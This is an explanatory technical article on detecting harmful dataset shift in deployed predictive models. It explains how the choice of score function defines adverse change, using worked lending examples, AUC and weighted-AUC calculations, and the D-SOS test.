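# How the choice of score function defines adverse change under dataset shift

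## Dataset shift, and why not every change is harmful

Dataset shift is a difference between the data used to build and test a predictive model and the data the model is later applied to. The model takes inputs, the facts available about a case, and predicts a label, the answer someone wants to know. For example, a bank might fit a model to its past loans, with income, debts and occupation as the inputs and repayment or default as the label. The bank then uses the model for years on people who differ from those past borrowers, or who resemble them but live in a different economy. Formally, dataset shift is any difference between the old and new joint distributions of inputs and labels, where a joint distribution describes how likely each combination of inputs and label is. Some shifts ruin a model's predictions, but many leave them about as good as they were, and a few improve them.

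Any check for dataset shift compares a reference sample, which represents the conditions under which someone accepted the model as good enough, with a new sample of cases that arrived after deployment. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies suggest that hospitals define the baseline characteristics of their input images when they accept a model and then watch for drift from that baseline, because scanners, imaging protocols and patient populations all change. A bank could similarly use the loans on which it first tested its model as the reference. If it used last month's applicants instead, it could easily miss slow change, since each month would look much like the one before.

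### Covariate, label and concept shift

The joint distribution P(X, Y) of inputs X and label Y can be split in two ways. One is P(X), how common each kind of input is, times P(Y | X), how often each label goes with a given input. The other is P(Y), how common each label is, times P(X | Y), how the inputs are distributed among cases with a given label. The usual names for shifts are based on these factors.

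In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y | X) does not. For example, after an advertising campaign at universities, more students apply for loans, but a student with a given income and debts repays as often as before. In label shift, P(Y) changes but P(X | Y) does not. For example, if a rival lender lures away a random third of the good borrowers, defaulters make up a larger share of those who remain, but the distribution of features within each group stays the same. In concept shift, P(Y | X) changes, as when interest rates rise and applicants with the same income and debts default more often than before.

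Real changes may not fit just one of these categories. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) give an example from medical diagnosis. An epidemic changes how common a disease is, while mutations and partly effective vaccines change its symptoms, so the shift is neither pure covariate shift nor pure label shift. The categories also overlap, because label shift usually changes P(Y | X) too. For example, when loan defaults become more common, an applicant with the same features is more likely to default.

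Labels often come late. A bank, for example, may wait years to learn whether a loan will be repaid. Much monitoring therefore looks only at inputs, so it can't detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026), which studies monitors for models that predict from tabular data, lists concept shift as undetectable without labels from the new data.

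### Loss, risk and harm

Whether a shift did damage depends on how well the model does before and after it. A loss is a number for how wrong one prediction was; the plainest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk of a model is its expected loss over a distribution, which for this plain loss is simply its error rate. Podkopaev and Ramdas treat a shift as harmful only when

R_new > R_ref + ε,

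where R_new and R_ref are the risks on the new and the reference distribution and ε is a tolerance that the user fixes in advance. With a reference error rate of 5% and a tolerance of 2 points, a lender would start to worry above 7%. A broader term is adverse shift: a shift that makes the new sample worse by a stated standard, of which risk is one. A benign shift does not make it worse by that standard.

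The size of a shift in the data and the resulting rise in risk are separate quantities. Suppose the bank's model is wrong about 2% of salaried applicants, 2% of pensioners and 30% of the self-employed, whose incomes are hard to judge.

| | Salaried | Pensioners | Self-employed | Overall error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference sample | 60% | 30% | 10% | 4.8% |
| After the bank opens a branch in a retirement town | 30% | 60% | 10% | 4.8% |
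| After a campaign aimed at small businesses | 55% | 25% | 20% | 7.6% |

The new branch changed the make-up of the applicants far more than the campaign did (30 points of the total moved from one group to another, against 10), and the error rate stayed where it was. The campaign raised it by more than half. As long as the error rate within each group holds steady, the arithmetic is

R_new − R_ref = Σ (q_g − p_g) · e_g,

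where p_g and q_g are the reference and new shares of group g, and e_g is the model's error rate in that group. Movement between groups with equal error rates cancels out. Nguyen and colleagues give the general version: the change in accuracy depends only on how the shift moves probability onto or off the cases that the model gets wrong. An accurate model gets few cases wrong, which leaves a great deal of room for the data to move without consequence. The size of a shift does cap the harm, since a change in the make-up of 10% of applicants cannot raise the error rate by more than 10 points, but Nguyen and colleagues note that shifts in benchmark data rarely reach a cap of this kind.

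Label shift can be harmless too. Podkopaev and Ramdas construct two classes as round clouds of points whose centres lie four standard deviations apart, then cut the share of one class from 70% to 30%. A model with its boundary halfway between the clouds misclassifies about 2.3% of each class, so its overall error rate is the same under either mix. They conclude that a warning system should separate harmful shifts from benign ones, and that separating covariate shift from label shift matters much less.

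### Tests, alarms and the AUC

Samples vary by chance, so two samples from the same distribution will rarely match exactly. A statistical test allows for this. It starts from a null hypothesis, a default claim that the tester gives up only on strong evidence. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), which compares methods for detecting shift, tests the null hypothesis that the reference inputs and the new inputs have the same distribution. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If a monitor raises an alarm whenever the p-value falls below 0.05, about 5% of checks will produce a false alarm when the null hypothesis is true. Power is the probability of an alarm when the null hypothesis is false.

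Under these definitions, if the null hypothesis is that the two distributions are equal, an alarm about the branch in the retirement town is not a false alarm, because the distributions did differ. The alarm is still useless. It should be called a benign-shift alarm to distinguish it from a false alarm, because a well-calibrated false-alarm rate does not protect against it.

A p-value also depends on both the size of a difference and the amount of data, whereas the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) measures only the size. It requires a score, one number for each observation, with higher meaning worse. The AUC is the chance that a random new observation scores higher than a random reference observation, with ties counting as half. Suppose the score is debt as a percentage of income, and three reference applicants score 10, 30 and 40 while three new applicants score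 20, 50 and 60. The new applicant at 20 scores higher than one reference applicant, and those at 50 and 60 score higher than all three. The new applicant therefore scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, which gives an AUC of about 0.78. An AUC of 0.5 means no difference in this sense, 1 means that every new observation scores above every reference observation, and anything below 0.5 means that the new scores tend to be lower.

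### Why large samples set off alarms

Chance variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a hundred times as much data lets a test detect a difference one-tenth as large. Suppose applicants' incomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $30,000, and the average rises by $600, too little to matter for anyone's loan. A standard test of equal averages at the 5% level then behaves as follows.

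| Applicants in each sample | Chance of an alarm over the $600 rise | Rise that would set off an alarm four times in five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 7% | about $3,760 |
| 10,000 | 29% | about $1,190 |
| 100,000 | 99% | about $380 |
| 1,000,000 | practically 100% | about $120 |

When income itself is the score, the AUC for the same $600 rise is 0.506 in every row, because the rows differ only in the amount of data. Tests that compare whole distributions, not just averages, behave the same way. Two samples from different months almost never come from exactly the same distribution, since wages rise gradually, an office closes, or a form gets a new default option. With enough data, a test is therefore almost certain to reject, and the rejection carries almost no information.

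In *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019) describe a system that hundreds of product teams at Google use to check several petabytes of production data a day. They found statistical tests for changes in distribution "too sensitive and also uninformative" for the amounts of data typical of machine-learning pipelines, and looked for other ways to measure change. Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) also cite earlier work in which comparing new data with a rolling sample of past data led to too many false positive alerts.

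One remedy is to drop the p-value and set a limit on the size of the difference. Google Cloud's *The ML.VALIDATE_DATA_SKEW function* describes a tool that does this. For categorical features, its default measure is the L-infinity distance, the largest change in any category's share, and its default limit is 0.3. If home owners went from 40% to 60% of applicants and no other category's share changed by more, the distance would be 0.2 and the tool would not flag the change.

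A fixed limit fails when samples are small, because chance alone can exceed it. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring with every daily batch drawn from the reference data, so every alarm was false. With the customary limit of 0.2, the population stability index, which compares histograms and is common in credit scoring, raised an alarm on all 30 days when batches held 50 people. It did so on 29 days with batches of 100, on about 12 days with batches of 150, and on fewer than two days with batches of 200.

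Even a perfect measure of a shift's size would not show whether the shift is harmful, because large shifts can also be benign. On a credit default dataset, Nguyen and colleagues found that accuracy was 2.8 percentage points lower on the shifted data than on the reference data. Four of the five standard shift detectors they examined more closely on this dataset distinguished shifted batches from unshifted ones with an AUC of 1.000. On another dataset, the task was to predict who has a high income, and the shifted data came from women, fewer of whom had high incomes. The correct answer was usually "low", and the model's accuracy rose by 9.4 percentage points. Twelve of the 15 existing detectors in the comparison still raised an alarm almost every time.

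The benign label on the credit data is debatable. Nguyen and colleagues count a fall in accuracy as harmful if it exceeds 4.8 points, a threshold they derive from how precisely they could measure accuracy on 1,280 cases. A bank that loses money on every extra default might well set the threshold below 2.8 points. The label on the income data is harder to dispute, at least for someone who cares about overall accuracy.

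### What wrong alarms cost

Someone has to investigate every alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas mention delays and a substantial rise in the cost of running a model, and the cost rises further if the team retrains a model that had nothing wrong with it. Repeated testing makes false alarms likely even if nothing ever changes: one test a day at the 5% level has a 79% chance of raising at least one in 30 days. Singh describes the usual result as alarm fatigue, when engineers begin to ignore the alerts or switch them off. The team then misses useful alarms as well as needless ones.

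When a harmful shift goes undetected, the model's mistakes keep doing damage until someone notices them. Rabanser and colleagues point out that ordinary software often stops with an error message when it receives the wrong kind of input, whereas machine-learning systems tend to fail silently. For example, a bank whose lending model has become inaccurate keeps granting loans and discovers the problem only when borrowers default.

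Detection delay also matters, because a degraded model can go on scoring patients until the shift is caught. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of auditing for clinical risk models, tested a monitor on streams of patient data with artificial shifts. At its reference setting, the monitor caught 40 of 48 shifts, with an average delay of 2.5 time windows, or roughly 3,000 patients, and raised 27 false alarms. In a smaller trial on diabetes and sepsis, the strictest threshold eliminated false alarms. The monitor still caught four of six shifts, as it had at looser settings, but the average delay grew from 1.25 windows to 5.25.

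Monitoring for any change in the data can still be useful. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, whose test cases include the arrival of COVID-19 in chest X-rays, reports that a model's measured performance is a poor guide to whether its input data have drifted, and argues for tracking the inputs where labels are expensive or slow. For a bank that will not see this year's defaults until later, a change in its applicants may be the only early evidence. But a test of equal distributions can't help the bank decide whether the change is like the retirement town or the small-business campaign. If an alarm is meant to signal harm, it also needs a criterion for which changes are worse.

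## How a score function gives "worse" a meaning

Two distributions can differ without either one being worse. A common way to supply the missing direction is a score, such as the debt ratio in the AUC example. Formally, a score function is a map

s : Z → ℝ

from the set Z of possible observations to the real numbers, with higher meaning worse. An observation can be an input x alone or an input together with its label, (x, y). The rule may also draw on the deployed model and the reference data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, for example, write a score as s(x, f, D), where f is a trained model and D its training data. The scores they discuss often run the other way, high for familiar inputs, and need a minus sign before higher means worse.

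A bank could score applicants by debt as a share of income, by how far their income is from the reference average or, years later, by how much money it lost on them. *Finding Distributions that Differ, with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025), a paper on detecting groups whose data differ from a reference group, lists similar options. An analyst interested in changes in either direction in a single quantity can estimate its centre from half of the reference data and score all other data by distance from that centre. If the data include features and labels, the score can be a model's error. The power of the test depends on which score is chosen.

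### Only the ordering matters

Many tests on scores use only their ranks. The AUC from the previous section is of this kind. Written with the score, it is

AUC(s) = P(s(Z_new) > s(Z_ref)) + ½ · P(s(Z_new) = s(Z_ref)),

where Z_new and Z_ref are random observations from the new and the reference distribution. Nothing in the formula depends on how far apart two scores are. In the earlier example with six applicants, squaring every score turns 60 into 3,600, but the new applicant still scores higher in seven of the nine pairs. *A Bipartite Ranking Approach to the Two-Sample Problem* (2023) gives the general rule: a strictly increasing transformation of the score leaves the ROC curve, and hence the area under it, unchanged. For a rank-based test, two scores that put all observations in the same order are the same score. Reversing the order turns the AUC into 1 − AUC, so if low debt counted as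 worse, the same six applicants would give 0.22 instead of 0.78.

Ranking losses discards their size, which sometimes matters. Suppose a lender uses money lost as the score. Three reference loans lost $2,000 each, and three new ones lost $1,000, $1,000 and $10,000. The average loss has doubled, yet the AUC is 0.33, because only one new loan lost more than the reference loans. This can't happen when each case has a loss of 0 or 1, because the AUC then exceeds 0.5 exactly when the error rate has risen.

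### Four worked cases

A reference distribution with a single input allows exact calculation. The input x is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The label is 1 when x + noise > 0 and 0 otherwise. The noise is independent of x and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The model predicts 1 when x > 0, which is the best possible rule here. For a bank, x could measure how far an applicant's finances lie above or below the point where repayment and default are equally likely, and the noise would represent everything the application form leaves out.

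The model is wrong when the noise has the opposite sign to x and is larger. Write x = σU and noise = τV, where U and V are independent standard normal variables and σ and τ are the two standard deviations. The point (U, V) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the angle whose tangent is |V|/|U| is uniform between 0 and π/2. The noise is larger than x when this angle exceeds arctan(σ/τ), and it has the opposite sign half of the time. That gives

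error rate = arctan(τ/σ) / π.

With σ = 1 and τ = 0.5, the reference error rate is arctan(0.5)/π, or 14.8%. Four shifts start from here.

- Case A: inputs crowd at the decision boundary. The standard deviation of x falls to 0.5, as when a bank attracts more borderline applicants. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a shift of this kind, in which the boundary stays put while the data of both classes move closer to it.
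- Case B: inputs spread out. The standard deviation of x rises to 2, so clear-cut applicants, good and bad, replace borderline ones.
- Case C: labels become noisier. The inputs stay as they were, but the standard deviation of the noise doubles to 1, as in a recession where job losses hit borrowers whom the form cannot single out.
- Case D: a new class appears. One observation in ten belongs to a class that was absent from the reference data. All of its members sit at x = 4, and the model gets every one of them wrong. They could be fraudsters whose forged papers make them look like excellent borrowers. Reference data can lack a class for mundane reasons, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* mentions classes that are too expensive, too dangerous or too infrequent to collect.

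The formula covers Cases A to C. In Case D, the error rate is 0.9 × 14.8% + 10%, or 23.3%.

### Two scores in opposite order

Two possible scores for these inputs are |x| and −|x|. The reference density is highest at 0 and falls steadily on both sides, so |x| is a rarity score, with higher values for rarer inputs. The score −|x| measures closeness to the decision boundary. Under reference conditions, the model is wrong about 50% of inputs at the boundary, 16% at a distance of 0.5 and 2% at a distance of 1, so −|x| is higher for inputs the model is more likely to get wrong. Someone could defend either score as a measure of trouble, but the two rank inputs in opposite orders.

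| | Error rate | AUC of the rarity score | AUC of the closeness score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | 14.8% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Case A: inputs crowd at the boundary | 25.0% | 0.295 | 0.705 |
| Case B: inputs spread out | 7.8% | 0.705 | 0.295 |
| Case C: labels become noisier | 25.0% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Case D: a new class appears | 23.3% | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The AUCs follow from the same argument about angles. In Case A, a new input is 0.5 · U and a reference input is V. The new input is farther from 0 when |V|/|U| < 0.5, that is, when the angle is below arctan(0.5). Since the angle is uniform between 0 and π/2, the AUC of the rarity score is

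(2/π) · arctan(0.5) ≈ 0.295.

Replacing 0.5 with 2 gives 0.705 for Case B. In Case D, the ordinary 90% of the new sample have an even chance of scoring above a reference point, and the other 10%, at x = 4, score above almost all reference points. The AUC is therefore 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55.

A team that monitors closeness to the boundary would get an alarm in Case A, where the error rate rises by ten points, and none in Case B, where it almost halves. A team that monitors rarity would get no alarm in Case A and an alarm for the benign shift in Case B. But closeness is not always the better score. In Case D, the forged applications lie far from the boundary, so by the closeness score they are the safest in the sample, and the new sample as a whole looks better than the reference. Li and colleagues give a similar example with images, in which a classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently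 misclassify an aeroplane because it learned only the features that separate cats from dogs.

A team could also ignore the direction and raise an alarm whenever the AUC is far from 0.5. The two scores would then always agree, because their AUCs are equally far from 0.5. But the alarms would treat Cases A and B alike, which is the same weakness that tests for equal distributions have.

### The weight on high scores and the size of change tolerated

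The designer of a monitor chooses a score, how much extra weight to give high scores, and how large a change to tolerate. Each choice can change while the others stay fixed, though people often discuss them as if they were a single choice.

Weight matters because shifts with the same AUC can differ greatly among the highest scores. Under the rarity score, Case D has an AUC of 0.55, and so does a mild spreading of the inputs that raises their standard deviation from 1 to 1.17. In the reference sample, 1% of inputs lie more than 2.58 away from 0, compared with 2.8% after the mild spreading and 10.9% in Case D. A weighted AUC, which counts differences among high scores more, separates the two shifts without changing the score. *Concentration Inequalities for Two-Sample Rank Processes with Application to Bipartite Ranking* (2021) defines the score and the weighting separately. A scoring function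 ranks the observations, and a function φ sets how much each rank counts. If φ(u) is u for ranks above a cut-off and 0 below it, only the top of the ranking contributes.

The tolerance sets how much worse performance can get before the change counts as harmful. *Suitability Filter* (2025) presents a test of whether a classifier's accuracy on a user's data falls short of its accuracy on the test data by more than an explicit margin m. The error rate rises by 10.2 points in Cases A and C and by 8.5 in Case D. With a tolerance of 5 points, all three changes are harmful; with 9 points, only A and C are; and with 12 points, all three are benign. Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that the limit could also be a relative increase in risk or a fixed floor, such as 80% accuracy. With that floor, all three would be harmful.

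Neither decision corrects for a score oriented in the wrong direction. In Case A, the AUC of the rarity score is already below 0.5, so a larger tolerance only makes an alarm less likely. Giving high scores more weight doesn't help either, because almost none of the new inputs lie in the region that held the rarest 1% of the reference sample.

### Shifts that leave the scores unchanged

In Case C, both scores have an AUC of exactly 0.5, and no other fixed score that uses only inputs would do better, because if x has the same distribution in both samples, then so does s(x) for every function s. More data don't help, and any alarm comes from chance. Monitoring the model's predictions or its stated confidence doesn't help either, since these are also functions of x. Even the labels on their own would not reveal Case C, because half of them are 1 both before and after the shift. Only labels matched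 to their inputs show that the model has become less accurate.

Experiments confirm this. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites a benchmark by Lukats and colleagues (2024) in which fully label-free detectors could not detect changes in P(Y | X) unless the inputs shifted too. The paper's own evaluation tracked several substitutes for accuracy, including model uncertainty and disagreement between models. Pure concept shift changed each of them by exactly zero, in every time window and in both domains. This result mostly confirms the proof, but it also rules out the hope that a large enough collection of input-only scores would catch what each one misses.

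Even a score that uses labels can fail to reveal a very large shift. *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) gives an example with two variables, x and y, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a correlation of 0.5. The score was the probability density of y given x under the old distribution, so a low value meant a surprising label. (With a minus sign, higher would again mean worse.) A running test statistic was computed from the ranks of these scores and was designed to grow as evidence of a change accumulated. It passed 10^255 when both means moved to 2, but did not grow at all when the mean of x moved to 20 and that of y to 10, even though the new points formed an entirely separate cluster.

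The test missed the larger shift because the old distribution predicts that y will average half of x. At x = 20 it predicts 10, which matches the new average, but at x = 2 it predicts 1 and the new average was 2. The larger shift therefore left every forecast as good as before and the prediction intervals just as narrow. Hallberg Szabadváry concludes that the choice of score implicitly determines which shifts such a test can monitor, and notes that a score for distance from the old centre of the data would have detected this one. Whether missing it was a failure depends on the monitor's purpose, since the shift did no harm to a forecaster who cared only about valid predictions.

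### Does a score define harm or estimate it?

Kamulete (2022), in *Test for non-negligible adverse shifts*, proposes a test that works with almost any score and lets users define what "worse" means by choosing one. The idea behind it can be put as an argument:

1. A shift is adverse when it makes the new sample worse than the reference sample.
2. To judge one sample worse than another, someone needs an ordering of observations from better to worse.
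3. The two distributions do not contain such an ordering. They show only which observations have become more common and which less.
4. A score function supplies an ordering.

If the premises hold, a shift is adverse only relative to a score, and whoever picks the score decides which shifts are adverse. Premise 3 looks secure because both teams in Case A had the same two samples and knew both distributions completely, yet reached opposite verdicts.

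But premise 4 provides only an ordering, which may not be the right one. Podkopaev and Ramdas define harm as a rise in risk beyond a tolerance, and expressly contrast this criterion with Kamulete's use of outlier scores. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies the same criterion to the average risk since deployment. On this view, harm is a fact about loss, and a score is a tool for estimating it. The view also implies that the team that monitored rarity in Case A was mistaken, rather than using "worse" in a different sense, because its model had begun to get a quarter of cases wrong. Case C is an even stronger objection to the claim that scores define harm, because if an input-only score settled the matter, a rise in the error rate from 14.8% to 25.0% would be benign by definition.

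Experiments also show that how harmful a change looks can differ greatly from how much it increases loss. Podkopaev and Ramdas fed a digit-recognition network images that they had blurred, shifted or covered with zigzag lines. Shifting arguably looks the least harmful to a person, but it reduced the network's performance the most. In another experiment, they built a score from the true labels, so that it reflected the model's performance, and applied the same kind of test as Hallberg Szabadváry's. The test behaved much the same under two slow drifts in class proportions, although only one of them harmed the model. This is partly because the test is designed to detect any departure from constant conditions and has no benchmark for acceptable performance. Still, a score can respond to performance without showing how much harm has occurred.

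When the aim is good predictions, most scores only estimate harm, as the objection says, but someone still has to choose the loss. A loss is itself a score function, since it takes an observation (x, y) and returns a number, with higher meaning worse. Podkopaev and Ramdas list several candidates. Mistakes can all count the same or count more for some labels than for others. For a model that states probabilities, the loss can be the Brier score, the squared difference between those probabilities and what happened, which has several versions when there are more than two classes. For a model that gives a set of possible answers, the loss can be 1 whenever the set leaves out the true one.

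How bad each worked case is depends on which of these losses we use. In Case D, if a mistake about the new class carries less than 0.148 times the loss of an ordinary mistake, the average loss falls, so the arrival of the new class is an improvement. Cases A and C have the same error rate, 25.0%, but Case C is Case A with both the inputs and the noise doubled. If the loss from a mistake is proportional to how far x + noise lies on the wrong side of zero, Case C is exactly twice as bad as Case A.

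Podkopaev and Ramdas found a disagreement of this kind in a simulation with four overlapping classes whose proportions changed. On average, all three versions of the Brier score they compared got worse by a similar amount. But in the region where the classes overlapped most, the version that scores only the probability of the predicted label did not get significantly worse.

Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, differs more sharply from the error rate. Suppose the model also outputs the probability that the label is 1, and that these probabilities are correct under reference conditions. At x = 0.5 the output is 84%. In Case A, 84% of inputs at x = 0.5 still have the label 1, so calibration is unchanged. The error rate has risen by ten points because more inputs are uncertain, and the model's probabilities correctly reflect that uncertainty. In Case C,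 only 69% of inputs at x = 0.5 have the label 1, so the model's 84% is too high. A hospital that uses these probabilities to decide who needs a second opinion might regard Case A as extra work and Case C as a danger.

Premise 2 also doesn't cover calibration, which is a property of a set of predictions rather than of any single one. The same is true of a gap in error rates between two groups of people. Standards like these apply to a whole sample without first ordering its members, so the claim that a score defines adverse change can hold only for standards that are sums or averages over individual cases.

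Within those limits, a score can either define "worse" or estimate it, depending on what its users would do with further information. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm and the labels later show that the loss did not rise. If the team would then withdraw the alarm, it was using the score to estimate loss, and the estimate was wrong. If the team would stand by the alarm, it was using the score as its definition of "worse". For example, a regulator might approve a diagnostic model only for patients like those in its trials. An increase in patients outside that range would then be an adverse change even if the model diagnosed them well and the error rate fell, as in Case B. Kamulete's wording allows both uses, since users may choose their notion of "worse" and the options include "proxies for predictive performance", which are estimates.

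Estimating the loss from a score requires some reason to believe that the two move together. The closeness score tracks the error rate in Cases A and B because labels still depend on inputs as they did before, but it fails in Cases C and D because that relationship has changed. A team without labels cannot check whether it has changed. Zhang and colleagues raise the same difficulty about label-free risk monitoring, whose guarantees against false alarms require assumptions about the deployed model's calibration that are hard to validate.

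## Turning scores into a test for adverse shift

D-SOS ("dataset shift with outlier scores") is a statistical test that takes the scores of a reference sample and a new sample and returns a p-value. It is one-sided, so it can raise an alarm only when the new scores lean high. Kamulete built it because tests of equal distributions react to minor differences. Its null hypothesis is supposed to be that the new sample is "not substantively worse" than the reference. The test statistic is simple enough that we can calculate how well D-SOS separates substantively worse samples from slightly worse ones.

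### From contamination rates to a weighted AUC

The contamination rate C(s) of a sample is the share of its scores above a threshold s. Take the six applicants scored by debt as a percentage of income, with 10, 30 and 40 in the reference sample and 20, 50 and 60 in the new one. At a threshold of 45, the contamination rate is zero in the reference sample and two-thirds in the new one. At 25 it is two-thirds in both. Since the verdict depends on the threshold, D-SOS averages over all of them:

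T = ∫ C_new(s) · w(s) dF_ref(s), with w(s) = F_ref(s)²,

where F_ref(s) is the share of reference scores at or below s. Without the weights w, this would be the ordinary AUC. The weights are close to 0 at the lowest reference scores, 0.25 at the median, 0.81 at the 90th percentile and 1 at the top, so T is a weighted AUC (WAUC). Li and Fine (2010), in *Weighted area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, proposed the measure for selecting genes, because an earlier measure could not weight thresholds unequally and left many genes tied.

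T has a simpler form. Let r be the reference rank of a new observation, the share of reference scores that lie below its own. The observation adds to C_new at every threshold below its score and at none above, so its contribution to the integral is

∫₀^r u² du = r³/3.

Averaging over the new sample gives

T = ⅓ · E[r³].

D-SOS replaces each new score by its reference rank r, cubes the ranks, and takes a third of their mean to get the statistic T. If nothing has changed, r is uniform between 0 and 1, its cube averages 1/4, and T is 1/12, or about 0.083. T reaches its maximum of 1/3 when every new observation scores above the whole reference sample. Moving one observation from the bottom to the median raises its cubed rank by 0.125, while moving it from the 90th percentile to the top raises it by 0.271.

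A result about rank tests helps to explain which shifts the cube suits. *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (2023) considers outliers whose scores behave like the largest of k ordinary scores, and gives the most powerful rank test for detecting them when they are few. For k = 2 this is the test based on the ordinary AUC, and for k = 4 it essentially sums cubed ranks. D-SOS is therefore close to the best rank test when a few new observations look like the worst of four ordinary ones. Such an observation outscores a random reference observation four times in five. If the whole sample moves up slightly, other weights can do better.

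### The worked cases

Chance variation in T has a simple formula too. When r is uniform, r³/3 has variance (1/7 − 1/16)/9 = 1/112. The reference sample adds the same amount per observation, because its own sampling error moves the ranks. In large samples with no shift, T is therefore approximately normal with mean 1/12 and variance

(1/112) · (1/n_new + 1/n_ref).

With 1,000 observations in each sample, the standard deviation is 0.0042. The table gives T for the four worked cases under the rarity score |x| and the closeness score −|x|, and how many standard deviations each value is from 1/12.

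| | Change in error rate | T, rarity score | T, closeness score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Case A: inputs crowd at the boundary | +10.2 points | 0.022 (−14.4) | 0.144 (+14.4) |
| Case B: inputs spread out | −7.0 points | 0.175 (+21.7) | 0.044 (−9.4) |
| Case C: labels become noisier | +10.2 points | 0.083 (0) | 0.083 (0) |
| Case D: a new class appears | +8.5 points | 0.108 (+5.9) | 0.075 (−2.0) |

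In Case A, the same data are 14 standard deviations better or worse, depending on the sign of the score. Changing the sample size or significance level would not reconcile the two results, so a badly chosen score makes D-SOS give the wrong answer with high confidence.

In Case B, unlike in Case A, the two scores are not equally far from the no-change value. The WAUC lacks the symmetry of the ordinary AUC because reversing the score also moves the heavy weights to the other end of the data.

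Case D shows what the weights achieve. Its AUC under the rarity score is 0.55, which is 3.9 standard deviations above 0.5 with 1,000 observations in each sample. The WAUC raises this to 5.9. The mild spreading of inputs that also has an AUC of 0.55 reaches 4.7, with a T of 0.103 against 0.108 for Case D. So the weights do separate the two shifts, though not by much. In general, if a share ω of the new sample scores above everything in the reference and the rest is unchanged,

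T = (1 − ω)/12 + ω/3 = 1/12 + ω/4.

A new class that makes up 10% of the sample can therefore raise T by at most 0.025, however extreme its members are. This limit keeps a few extreme values from distorting the test.

### How D-SOS gets its p-values

If the score is a fixed rule, such as |x|, the normal approximation above gives a p-value. A permutation test, which does not need the approximation, pools the two sets of scores, then repeatedly shuffles the labels "reference" and "new" at random and recomputes T. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which T exceeds the observed value. This works because, if nothing has changed, the observations are exchangeable, meaning that any assignment of them to the two samples was equally likely. *Dataset Shift with Outlier Scores* (Kamulete, 2025), the manual for an R package that implements D-SOS, recommends permutations for small samples and the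 faster normal approximation for large ones.

Most useful scores have to be learned from data. This is a problem when the reference observations helped to train the score and the new ones did not. Suppose the score is the distance to the nearest observation in the reference sample. Each reference observation then scores zero, because its nearest observation is itself, while almost every new observation has a positive score. T therefore reaches its maximum of 1/3 even if both samples come from the same distribution. Model errors have a milder form of this problem, because a model usually fits its training cases better than new ones. Shuffling the scores after training does not help, because they are not exchangeable.

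The manual warns that comparing in-sample reference scores with out-of-sample new scores invalidates the test. Its fix is to score a validation set that was not used to build either the model or the score, and use that as the reference sample. The bank would therefore compare new applicants with loans it held back when it fitted its model, because using the training loans would make almost any new month look worse.

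Some scores must learn from both samples, including the domain-classifier score, which estimates the probability that an observation comes from the new sample. D-SOS can handle these in three ways:

- Permutation with refitting trains the score again after every shuffle. The shuffled samples then go through exactly the same procedure as the real ones, but the method may need to train the score a thousand times or more. Kamulete's implementation stops early when the outcome is obvious.
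- Sample splitting trains the score on half of each sample and computes T on the other half. It needs only one round of training, and the normal approximation applies, but half of the data play no part in the test itself.
- Out-of-bag scoring uses a property of random forests, which average many decision trees, each trained on a random draw from the data. Every observation is missing from some of the draws, so the trees that never saw it can score it. One forest gives out-of-sample scores for all observations.

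### What the simulations found

Kamulete compared these versions with other tests on simulated data. The observations came from a mixture of two multivariate normal distributions, with 4, 8 or 16 inputs and 400, 800 or 1,600 observations in each sample. Nine settings had no shift. The other 135 covered five types of shift at three intensities:

- the larger component of the mixture became the smaller one, for example going from 55% to 45% of the sample;
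- 1%, 2% or 4% of the new sample came from a component that the reference lacked;
- the mean of one input in one component moved by 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4;
- the variance of one input in one component grew by 10%, 20% or 40%;
- two independent inputs became correlated in one component, with a correlation of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4.

Kamulete ran each of the 144 settings 500 times, always using the domain-classifier score from a random forest. Kamulete treated two tests as practically tied in a run if neither p-value was more than twice the other, and estimated which result was most probable for each setting.

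| Version of D-SOS | Compared with | Ties | Wins | Losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sample splitting | Classifier test with the ordinary AUC | 110 | 34 | 0 |
| Out-of-bag | Energy test | 81 | 37 | 26 |
| Out-of-bag | D-SOS with sample splitting | 108 | 36 | 0 |
| Out-of-bag | D-SOS with permutation | 144 | 0 | 0 |

The comparison with the classifier test is the cleanest because both tests used the same algorithm and split the data, so they differed mainly in whether the final statistic was the AUC or the WAUC. Weighting never made the test worse and sometimes improved it. The third comparison measures the loss from sample splitting, and the last suggests that out-of-bag scoring avoids refitting without losing power.

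The energy test compares distances between the two samples with distances within each, and needs no score. D-SOS dominated it when inputs became correlated, but tended to lose when the mixture proportions changed and when the new sample contained a few observations from an unfamiliar component. Kamulete attributes these losses to the WAUC's robustness to outliers, and regards that robustness as desirable for avoiding false alarms.

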